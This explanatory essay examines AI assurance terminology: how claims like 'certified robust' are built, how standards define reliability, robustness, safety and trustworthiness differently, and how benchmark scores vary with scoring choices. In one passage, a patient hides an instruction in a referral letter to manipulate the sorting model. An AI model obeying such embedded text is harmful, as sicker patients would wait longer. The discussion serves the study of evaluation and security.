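# Safety terminology in AI assurance and the record of harmonized vocabularies in other fields

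## What an assurance claim contains

Assurance gives people justified grounds for believing a statement about a system or an organization. A surveyor who inspects a house before a sale provides it, and so does an accountant who signs off a company's books. AI assurance involves gathering evidence for a statement that an AI model is reliable, robust, safe or trustworthy. The company that makes the statement often gathers the evidence itself. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes the work as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and includes AI developers among those who can do it.

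Standards bodies, legislators and research communities define those four adjectives differently. The vocabulary of assurance is also unsettled. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the UK government, notes that UK organizations can mean different things by the same term. Metrology (the science of measurement) and safety engineering had this problem long before AI did, and both built shared vocabularies in response, though a shared vocabulary may not make claims more truthful.

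Outside audits of AI developers are becoming a legal requirement in some places and a voluntary commitment in others. Most people will see the results as a word or two in a certificate, press release or sales brochure, so their beliefs about the product will depend on what they think those words cover.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE define assurance in their joint standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to a note in the standard, assurance is always about a claim, so the phrase "assured model" is incomplete without one.

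*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, shows what can happen when specialists leave their claims implicit. A security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts meet their reliability targets. Neither group asks whether a doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot looks acceptable in both reviews and the weakness remains. The gap is harder to see because security people talk of threats and exploits while safety engineers talk of hazards and mishaps.

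### From a property to a published claim

Suppose a company sells a model that sorts family doctors' letters to a hospital into urgent, soon and routine, and advertises it as "certified robust". The example and all its figures are invented.

Several steps lead to the phrase "certified robust". The hospital wants the sorting to stay reliable when letters are messy, a property called robustness. Someone turns this property into a requirement that spelling mistakes should change the urgency group of no more than 2% of letters. A laboratory then devises a test using 2,000 typed English letters from one hospital. It misspells 5% of the words in each letter, runs the model on both versions, and counts the letters whose urgency group changes. The count, 22 letters or 1.1%, is the evidence. An assessor at the laboratory reviews it, decides that the model meets the requirement, and issues a certificate,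 which the company's marketing department shortens to "certified robust".

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same sequence in general terms and adds surveillance, the repeated checking that keeps a certificate valid after it is issued. A set of NIST slides presents the sequence as four questions: how should the product perform, how do we know it performs, who says so, and what about next week? The last question matters a good deal for a model that its maker may retrain every few months.

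Meaning can be lost at any step, including the first. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and relies on a standard that covers only the cord. The pot can pass every test in that standard while its heating element remains dangerous. This can happen even when everyone is honest and measures correctly, because the requirement is narrower than the property the buyer had in mind.

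### The six parts

A complete claim names the object, the property, the conditions, the measure, the threshold and who checked. The table compares the company's slogan with what the laboratory established.

| Part | In "certified robust" | In the complete claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Missing | The referral model, version 3.1 |
| Property | "Robust", but against what? | A stable urgency group when letters contain spelling mistakes |
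| Conditions | Missing | Typed English letters from one hospital, with 5% of words misspelled |
| Measure | Missing | Share of letters that change group |
| Threshold | Missing | No more than 2% |
| Who checked | "Certified" suggests an outsider, without a name | A named laboratory, independent of the company |

The slogan includes half of one part of an assurance claim and a hint of another. A second hospital, where a third of the letters are scanned handwriting, could not learn from the slogan that the laboratory never tested the model on handwriting.

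This list of six simplifies the standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of an unambiguously defined property and the uncertainty about that value, and that applies for a given duration under stated conditions. The list of six includes duration under the conditions and uncertainty under the threshold. The standard's definition does not include who checked the claim. It also omits how to measure any particular property, which is outside the standard's scope.

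ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is a companion standard on assurance cases, the structured arguments that connect evidence to claims. One of its sample claims is that a memory board fails less than 10⁻³ times a year, or fewer than one failure per thousand boards per year. This short claim includes an object, property, measure and threshold, but not the temperature and workload that the figure assumes. Those belong in the assurance case's context, where its writer records definitions and assumptions. Each item of evidence also has its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions. In the hospital example, "typed letters from one hospital" would be in the scope of the laboratory's report, which a buyer who reads only the brochure would not see.

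### Who checked

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) provides the vocabulary for this part of the claim. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person, organization or claim. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general, so a successful assessment is only as informative as the requirement it checks.

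Testing means determining one or more characteristics of the object by following a procedure, so the laboratory's count of 22 letters is a test result. An audit is broader. The auditor gathers relevant information about the object and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Auditors often examine how an organization works and may never run its product.

The step after evidence is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the object meets the requirements. A company's attestation of its own product is called a declaration, and an independent body's is called a certification. Accreditation is an independent body's attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, so it would be a mistake to call a model "accredited."

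ISO/IEC sorts the people who check into three parties:

- **First party:** whoever provides the object. The company's own engineers belong here, and so does an outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control.
- **Second party:** whoever has a user's interest in the object. The hospital is one if it tries the model before buying. Consumer groups count as well, and so do regulators who act to protect the public.
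- **Third party:** whoever is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object, such as the laboratory.

Third-party assessors can be independent in this sense even though they are paid for their work, which, according to the NIST slides, gives them a financial interest in the assessment itself.

The word "audit" is less settled than the rest. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (NTIA, 2024) reserves it for independent evaluations and treats an audit as broader than a conformity assessment. For ISO/IEC, an audit is one of the activities within conformity assessment, and a company can audit itself. The older ISO/IEC definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote calls an audit a "systematic, independent, documented process", but the 2020 definition omits "independent". So if the referral company's own staff review the model,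 the company's claim that the model "passed an audit" is accurate under ISO/IEC's definition but not under NTIA's.

### What a word means and how to measure it

A conceptual definition explains what a word means, while an operational definition defines it by the procedure for measuring it. One conceptual definition of robustness is "keeping an acceptable level of performance when inputs change in specified ways." An operational one is "no more than 2% of letters change group after the laboratory misspells 5% of their words."

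For some properties, the conceptual and operational definitions are close. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard for water pipes that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and supplies a test of whether a sample withstands it. There is little room to argue about whether that test measures the right thing. There is much more room with robustness. A model that put every letter in the routine group would get a perfect score on the laboratory's test, because spelling mistakes would never change its answer, but it would be useless, and dangerous to patients with urgent conditions. Robustness is defined conceptually as acceptable performance, but the laboratory only counted changes in the model's answers and never checked whether the model had put the letters in the right group to begin with.

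*Position* (2025), by Wallach and colleagues, applies a four-level scheme from the social sciences to the evaluation of generative AI. The background concept is the range of meanings people attach to a word. For "robust", hospital staff may think of typing errors, bad scans, rare diseases and the Monday morning rush. The systematized concept is one explicit formulation chosen from that range. Measurement instruments are the procedures and materials used to apply the formulation, here the 2,000 letters, the misspelling software and the counting rule. The measurements are the results, here 22 letters. Separating these levels lets people tell whether they disagree about the concept, such as whether "robust" ought to include handwriting, or about the instrument, such as whether counting changed groups is a good way to measure robustness.

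AI evaluators often skip the explicit formulation. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) cites reviews that found evaluators often define "safety" and "robustness" weakly and end up testing what is easy to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a double reduction in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models. Researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a score.

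An accurate number is not enough to support a safety claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of self-driving cars, for which companies report crashes and disengagements (when the automated driving switches off or a human takes over). Even if a company counts both perfectly, a lower count does not establish that its cars are safer than a rival's until someone has shown how the count relates to safe driving under specified conditions.

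### False, unsupported and misleading claims

A claim about a product can misrepresent it by being false, by lacking support, or by leading its likely readers to believe more than anyone has shown. US advertising law covers all three in detail, mostly in policy statements of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency.

A claim is false if it contradicts the facts. "Certified robust" would be false if no outside body had issued a certificate, or if the laboratory had found that 6% of letters changed group and had refused to issue one. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) covers implied claims as well as express ones.

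A claim is unsupported if whoever makes it lacks adequate evidence at the time, even if it later turns out to be true. Suppose the company had tried only 40 letters and seen no change. A model that changes its answer on 4% of letters, double the permitted rate, would pass such a trial about one time in five. The FTC's statement on substantiation (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if later evidence proves the claim right, though the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof the ad claims. When an ad claims no particular level, how much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the consequences of error, which are serious for a model that determines how soon patients see a specialist.

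Misleading claims are harder to identify, because every word in them can be true and well supported. The laboratory exists, the certificate is genuine, and the model did cope with the spelling mistakes. A hospital manager who reads "certified robust" may still conclude that the model copes with handwriting, or with letters from any hospital, or that it sorts patients correctly. The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand it. If reasonable readers could take it in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for that meaning, and small print may not correct a misleading headline. Outlandish misreadings do not count, so a seller can call pastry made in America "Danish pastry" without deceiving the public. The agency also asks whether the claim is likely to affect a buyer's decision. It judges an advertisement aimed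 at doctors by what doctors know, so "certified robust" could be acceptable in a technical note for machine-learning engineers who know the test but misleading in a brochure for hospital managers.

The nearest official parallel to "certified robust" is in the US guides on environmental seals. eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval* gives the invented example of a globe-shaped seal with the word "EarthSmart", which an independent certifier awards to a product for low chemical emissions during use. On its own, the seal likely conveys that the product has far-reaching environmental benefits and that the certifier checked them all, so it is deceptive if the seller cannot substantiate those claims. Adding the words "for reduced chemical emissions during product usage" fixes the problem. The guides do not cover AI, but "certified robust" can easily be narrowed in the same way. "Certified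 to keep its urgency ratings stable when typed letters contain spelling mistakes" claims much less, and the laboratory's evidence supports it. The guides also hold the seller responsible for whatever a certification reasonably communicates, even when the certifier is a third party. By that rule, the referral company could not shift responsibility for misleading a hospital to the laboratory.

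## How definitions of reliability, robustness, safety and trustworthiness differ

The words "reliable", "robust", "safe" and "trustworthy" in AI assurance claims each have several official definitions. Engineers wrote the oldest ones. IEC 60050-192 (IEC, 2015) is an international vocabulary of dependability, and its definitions are free online in a dictionary called Electropedia. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 2014) is guidance for standards writers on how to deal with safety.

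Four newer documents cover AI or information technology. ISO/IEC 22989 is the basic international vocabulary of AI. ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) defines trustworthiness and its characteristics for information technology in general. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, a tree of characteristics and sub-characteristics for specifying and measuring the quality of an AI system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) covers reliability, robustness, safety and trustworthiness.

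ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee that writes the international AI standards, has compared its own terms in the working document *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, which reproduces the ISO/IEC 22989 entries used here.

| Source | Reliability | Robustness | Safety | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60050-192 (2015) | Ability to perform "as required, without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions | – | Sometimes part of dependability, or overlaps with it | Sometimes part of dependability, or overlaps with it |
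| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | – | – | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | – |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | "Property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | Ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances" | No entry in the committee's matrix | "Ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Two entries, one with IEC's wording | Ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Not leading, "under defined conditions", to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment | Same as 22989 |
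| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | A characteristic that includes robustness | Degree to which a system maintains its "functional correctness under any circumstances" | No definition of its own | Same as 22989 |
| NIST (2023) | IEC's wording, from TS 5723, plus "overall correctness" | TS 5723's wording, plus limiting harm in unexpected settings | TS 5723's wording | Seven characteristics, balanced to suit the context |

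Most of these texts are changing, so a certificate that cites any of them without a year is ambiguous. The 2015 edition of 60050-192 is current but under review, and Guide 51 entered a periodical review in October 2024. Voting on a generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 closed in November 2025, a few weeks after ISO/IEC began work on another amendment. TS 5723 is in its first edition. Voting on a second edition of 25059 closed in March 2026, and the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps the 2023 definition of robustness word for word. NIST is also revising its framework, according to the front page of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

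### Reliability

IEC's definition of reliability is incomplete until someone specifies a period, a set of conditions, and what performing "as required" means, and so what counts as a failure. According to the notes in Electropedia's entry for *reliability of an item*, the period can be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the units are clear. The conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance.

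Electropedia has a separate entry for reliability as a measure, defined as the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions. When the period starts at zero, engineers write this probability as R(t) and call it the survival function.

A model's reliability depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. In another invented example, the hospital-referral model fails by putting an urgent letter in the routine group once in 2,000 letters, and the hospital receives 2,000 letters a week. If these failures are independent, the probability of a week without one is (1 − 1/2000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The company could use the same failure rate to advertise the model as "99.95% reliable", which is the probability that it handles a single letter without failure. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a phrase once will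 probably misread it in every letter where it appears.

The AI vocabulary, 22989, uses a different definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results", taken from a vocabulary of information security. It mentions no period, conditions or failures. A model that makes the same mistake every time it is given the same letter is consistent. The mistake counts against its reliability if "intended" refers to the result its designers wanted for that letter, but not if it refers to the general way they built the model to work.

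NIST adopts the engineering wording for reliability and adds that reliability is a goal for the overall correctness of the system's operation, over a period that can include its entire lifetime. Adding correctness broadens the term, because a system's accuracy now counts towards its reliability. An AI system can also be retrained several times during its lifetime, and evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

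### Robustness

Defining robustness as keeping performance under "any circumstances" sets a much higher standard than defining it as keeping performance under "a variety of circumstances". No finite set of tests could show that a system meets the first standard. A note to the same definition in another ISO/IEC document, quoted in the matrix, makes this harder still by extending the circumstances beyond unusual inputs to things like hardware failure. Under the second standard, a variety might mean only three circumstances, and the seller could choose them. ISO/IEC 25059 handles this better by defining robustness as a degree, so a system can be partly robust.

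None of the three ISO/IEC definitions requires the level a system maintains to be good, so a model that puts every letter in the routine group could count as robust. In 25059, ISO/IEC prefers "functional correctness" because "performance" is more general, but a system can maintain a low level of either.

NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimize potential harm to people. A version of the referral model that detects handwritten letters and passes them to a clerk instead of sorting them would do what NIST asks. But its level of performance on those letters would fall to zero, so a strict reader of 22989 would call it less robust than a version that guesses.

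The sources also differ on where robustness belongs. It is a sub-characteristic of reliability in 25059 and in an ISO/IEC draft standard on testing neural networks. In TS 5723, reliability and robustness are separate characteristics of trustworthiness. The examples of such characteristics in 22989 include reliability but not robustness, even though 22989 defines robustness. NIST discusses robustness under the heading "valid and reliable", treats it as another word for generalizability, and says it contributes to validity and trustworthiness.

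ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, which could mislead a buyer. IEC's definition of reliability applies "under given conditions", while robustness concerns what happens when conditions change. A reader who knows the 25059 model can take "reliable" to cover both, but an electrical engineer would expect only the first. The model itself is also not entirely clear, because it lists "reliability" among the circumstances in which a robust system should stay correct, even though robustness is supposed to be part of reliability.

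### Safety

The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 wording, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", drops the word "harm" but keeps the idea, because the guide defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A safe product can therefore still injure someone. The definition also does not specify who decides how much risk is tolerable.

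TS 5723's definition, which NIST uses, has no threshold of tolerable risk. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This is stricter than Guide 51 within those conditions, because even a small and widely accepted danger seems to count, but looser outside them, because no danger there counts. A seller can therefore make many systems meet the definition by defining the conditions narrowly enough. A related definition in the matrix, from an ISO/IEC report on testing AI, begins "expectation that a system does not", which makes safety a belief about the system. NIST replaces "expectation" with "should".

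A definition can also change meaning when authors copy it without the definitions it depends on. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 took its definition of safety in a 2020 report on trustworthiness from Guide 51, but took its definition of risk from a standard on risk management, where risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and can be good or bad. Together, they define safety as freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, which could include a company's sales targets. The matrix marks this definition of safety, and the one beginning "expectation", as early working definitions that the committee has since deprecated. It shows no replacement in 22989, although that vocabulary lists safety as a characteristic of trustworthiness.

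In the draft second edition of 25059, CEN instead shows safety as a main characteristic with five sub-characteristics: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. A designer can build most of these into a product, but a product could have all five and still carry more risk than its users would tolerate.

### Safety and alignment

AI researchers use "safety" in more ways than the standards do. Some mean preventing accidents, while others mean alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and goals. Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that using "safety" to mean alignment is a mistake with practical consequences. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

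Khlaaf starts from the distinction engineers already make between system requirements and safety. A system requirement is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent. Needs and intent are subjective human values, she reasons, so alignment with human values is one kind of system requirement. For safety, engineers assume that the system meets its specification, ask what harm it could still do, and add functions that make the harm less likely or less severe. Anyone who treats alignment as safety has shown at best that the system does what people wanted, without asking whether what they wanted could hurt someone.

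She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for the turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. (Braking at that rate reduces a vehicle's speed by about 7 km/h every second.) A car that makes its turn by cutting in front of a motorcyclist, forcing them to brake harder than this, meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement, which protects other road users.

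The referral model can do harm in the same way. Suppose the hospital asks for a model that ranks letters by the urgency they express. Some family doctors write alarming letters, while others write two dry lines about tiredness and weight loss. A patient whose doctor writes the second kind of letter may wait months with an undiagnosed cancer. The model works as specified, so more testing against the specification would not reveal that the specification is flawed. A hazard analysis might, and could lead to a safety requirement that a nurse reads every routine letter that mentions unexplained weight loss.

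Researchers who use "AI safety" more broadly can reasonably reply that the definition of alignment Khlaaf quotes refers to human values, and most people's values include not running motorcyclists off the road. A system that serves its owner at a bystander's expense is therefore not aligned in that sense. Her argument works only if "human values" means the wishes of whoever ordered the system. Meeting safety requirements can also depend on alignment. An engineer can program the lane-change rule into a conventional controller, but a model that learns its behaviour has to learn to follow the rule, and if it doesn't reliably do what its developers intend, it may violate safety requirements too. Nobody can list in advance every hazard in every use of a general-purpose model, so it makes sense to work on how the model tends to behave before anyone knows where it will be used.

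Khlaaf anticipates part of this. She argues that developers who specify values to prevent harm still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because complex systems cause harm even while meeting well-intentioned specifications. The reply does not answer that point, which is the most important one for assurance. Evidence that a model has good values, however broadly defined, does not establish how often it endangers patients in a particular hospital. But Khlaaf also claims that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, and here the reply seems stronger. If a model that disregards its instructions is a hazard, making it follow them is a safety measure, just as maintaining a car's brakes is.

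General-purpose models have too many uses to assess, which is a problem for both sides. Khlaaf proposes specifying an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, and assessing the risks there. A developer with a model but no customer yet cannot do that, and may have only alignment results to publish. Those results can support a claim that the model is aligned according to a named test, but not that it is safe in the engineering sense.

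### Safety and security

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to stop something in the surroundings, often an attacker, from harming the system. If the referral model puts a heart patient in the routine group, the hospital has a safety problem. If a patient tries to jump the queue by hiding an instruction in a letter, the hospital has a security problem, and also a safety problem if someone sicker has to wait as a result.

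Some languages make the distinction between safety and security harder to express. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), writes that Chinese computer scientists and engineers have long translated both words as *anquan*. The UK government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize national security and criminal misuse, but a Chinese translation using *anquan* for both names doesn't show the change. The problem is worse in technical phrases that use both words. "Safety-security co-assurance", a method for coordinating the two kinds of work, becomes roughly "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance".

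Zhao, of Wuhan University, gives an example of how using the Chinese word *anquan* for both safety and security could affect a review. A company argues that its self-driving car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario it has identified. But an attacker might bypass the signature check on remote software updates and install code that changes how readily the car detects objects, a security threat that would defeat the safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may only ask whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for a model of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

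The proposed remedy is to keep *anquan* for safety and translate security as *anbao*, a word Chinese speakers already use for the protection of people and institutions. Official names would stay as they are, so an author would write the legal title of a cybersecurity standard and add the more precise term in a note.

The objection Zhao takes most seriously is that the present usage is fixed in laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications. He answers that authors can start with new papers and project documents, and that the old usage does more damage the longer it shapes forms and checklists. Others might object that *anbao* sounds like a word for guards, and he replies that "firewall" was once a word for a wall. A third objection is that safety and security are too entangled to separate. Zhao agrees that they are entangled, but says engineers can only study how one affects the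 other if they can tell them apart.

Zhao's case for the harm is weaker than his case for the distinction. His self-driving example is hypothetical, and he does not report any real review that missed a threat because of the word. He agrees that Chinese researchers know the difference and can explain it. English speakers have separate words for safety and security but can still miss a weakness that falls between the two, as with the robot that passed both a security review and a safety review while remaining open to a doctored sensor input. Separate words make it easier to ask for both kinds of evidence, but they do not ensure that anyone will.

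### Trustworthiness

The current ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness came from an attempt at harmonization. A group within ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology, collected an inventory of contributions, looked for common elements, and proposed defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. According to a note in ISO/IEC TS 5723, "verifiable" means that people can measure the ability and demonstrate it with objective evidence.

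This definition sets a standard of proof but doesn't specify what must be proved, which depends on who the stakeholders are and what they expect. TS 5723 lists fifteen characteristics as examples, from accountability to usability, and a separate note explains that different ones apply to different products. If the hospital's managers expect only that the model will be faster than their clerks, and the company can demonstrate that it is, then the model is trustworthy to the managers, although nobody may have asked the patients, who are also stakeholders, what they expect.

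NIST describes trustworthy AI by listing seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Organizations are supposed to balance these according to context, since improving one may weaken another, and NIST considers trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Trustworthiness is a matter of degree, so there is no obvious point at which a system counts as trustworthy.

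Fairness and explainability are on NIST's list but not among the fifteen in TS 5723, which includes usability and authenticity instead. A list can change for reasons unrelated to engineering. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. It is unclear whether the revised list will keep fairness in the same form.

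Electrical engineers already had an umbrella term, dependability, which means the ability to perform as and when required. Electropedia adds that a dependable item satisfies agreed stakeholder expectations and that people can have justified confidence in it. This is very close to what ISO/IEC now calls trustworthiness. Some engineers treat trustworthiness as one part of dependability, but in TS 5723 trustworthiness is the umbrella term and includes reliability, a core attribute of dependability.

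### One model, eight verdicts

The referral model shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose it sorts 2,000 letters a week at the first hospital, nearly all of them typed, and puts one urgent letter a week in the routine group. A nurse reads every routine letter within two working days and catches the mistake. The hospital's senior doctors accept the remaining delay because the clerks who used to sort the letters made the same mistake more often. Spelling mistakes, abbreviations and missing punctuation hardly affect the model, but it missorts one in eight handwritten letters. No one has checked whether it works equally well for patients from different backgrounds.

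| Word | Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | It always puts the same letter in the same group, and sorts as its designers intended |
| Reliable | IEC, if the hospital requires a week without failure | No | The probability of such a week is about 37% |
| Robust | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Yes | It copes with three kinds of messy letter |
| Robust | ISO/IEC 22989 | No | It does not cope with handwriting |
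| Safe | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Yes | The doctors consider the remaining risk tolerable |
| Safe | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | No | Even with typed letters, it endangers about one urgent patient a week |
| Trustworthy | ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Managers expected fewer mistakes than the clerks made, and the records confirm it |
| Trustworthy | NIST | Not yet | Nobody has examined fairness |

People could dispute several of these verdicts. A patients' group might reject the doctors' view of what is tolerable, and a security specialist might read "intended results" more strictly. Even so, without misreporting any test results, the company could call its model reliable, robust, safe and trustworthy, citing a published definition for each word, and a competitor could cite equally respectable definitions to deny all four claims.

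A buyer can't solve the problem by choosing the stricter source, because neither is stricter on every term. Reliability as defined in 22989 is easier to meet than in TS 5723, but robustness is harder. TS 5723 also has a strict definition of safety.

### Whether different fields need different meanings

Different fields can have good reasons to define the same word differently. An engineer who plans maintenance needs reliability as a probability over time, while a security specialist may care more about whether a system behaves consistently and as intended. A single compromise definition would probably serve both groups worse. ISO/IEC TS 5723 deliberately keeps several definitions of some words because they belong to different domains. For example, "integrity" can mean that nobody has altered data without authorization, or that the data is accurate and complete.

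The same defence works for some of the differences in the table. An engineer can use "reliability" for both an ability and the probability that measures it without much confusion, and replacing "performance" with "functional correctness" in ISO/IEC 25059 made the definition more precise. It is harder to say who needs robustness to hold under "any" circumstances and who needs it under "a variety" of them. Not all the differences follow the boundaries between fields, either. The same committee wrote ISO/IEC 22989 and 25059, and the definitions in 22989 also apply in 25059, so 25059 has two definitions of robustness.

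Alignment researchers and safety engineers also have reason to use terms differently, because they often study different things. Zhao, drawing on work by Bloomfield and Rushby, separates "safe AI", which is about the model, from "safe use of AI", which is about a deployed system, including its users, setting and someone responsible for the risk. Researchers can reasonably study the model by itself, but a hospital that buys the model is responsible for how it is used there and will naturally take "safe" to mean safe for its own patients.

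Specialists can keep their own meanings if they include the definition when making a claim to people outside their field. "Reliable" could become "reliable as defined in IEC 60050-192, over one week, where a failure is an urgent letter in the routine group". The phrase is ugly, but it lets a reader from any field see what the company is claiming. Zhao's suggestion to keep official Chinese names and explain them at first use follows the same principle. This approach works less well for contracts and laws, where the hospital and the company need to agree on one meaning before a patient is harmed.

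## How one word leads to different tests

Suppose the hospital and the company do agree to write the engineering definition of reliability into their contract: the model must perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. To test the model against this definition, someone still has to decide what counts as performing as required, which letters to test it on, how to mark each answer, how to combine the marks, and what combined score is high enough to pass.

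Here are two invented laboratories that both quote the contract's definition on the first page of their reports.

| Decision | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No urgent letter goes into the routine group | Every letter goes into the correct group |
| Test items | 1,000 typed letters from last year's files | 200 letters that doctors picked as difficult, some of them handwritten |
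| Scoring rule | The correct group is the one the clerks chose at the time | The correct group is the one two senior doctors agree on |
| Averaging | Share of letters without an error | Share of letters without an error in any of five rewordings |
| Pass mark | 99.5% | 90% |
| Result | 99.9%, pass | 71%, fail |

Both laboratories used the definition correctly, since it leaves all five decisions open. Laboratory A has the higher pass mark but a much easier test. It also relies on the clerks' judgments, so if they wrongly called an urgent letter routine, the model can repeat their mistake without penalty. The hospital can't tell from the two reports how much of the gap comes from harder letters and how much from stricter marking, because the laboratories made every decision differently.

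### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so testers have to argue that their questionnaire captures it.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language model benchmarks, tracing each one from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable when people cite its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

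The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured it. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. To compare results, 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

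The reviewers' judgements are somewhat uncertain. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label produce similar results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept, and checked whether the benchmarks in each group ranked the models in a similar order. The rankings were mostly similar for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. They often differed for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, where many correlations were close to zero or negative.

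In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice "refusal" test agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with other refusal tests.

The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

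The safety benchmarks may be good even if they correlate weakly, because bias may have several unrelated parts and each benchmark may measure one of them well. Either way, a buyer who reads "low bias" in a brochure can't tell from that phrase which part the company tested.

### Scoring rules and pass marks

Two evaluators can use the same benchmark and still get very different scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one small model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Much of the difference arises because the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, one package compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each possible answer, while another compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D.

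The same researchers then used one package and varied the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the answers and the scoring method. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, they could produce all six possible rankings of three models. An evaluator who favored one model could have found defensible settings that ranked it first. All three models were small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, so the effect may differ for larger ones.

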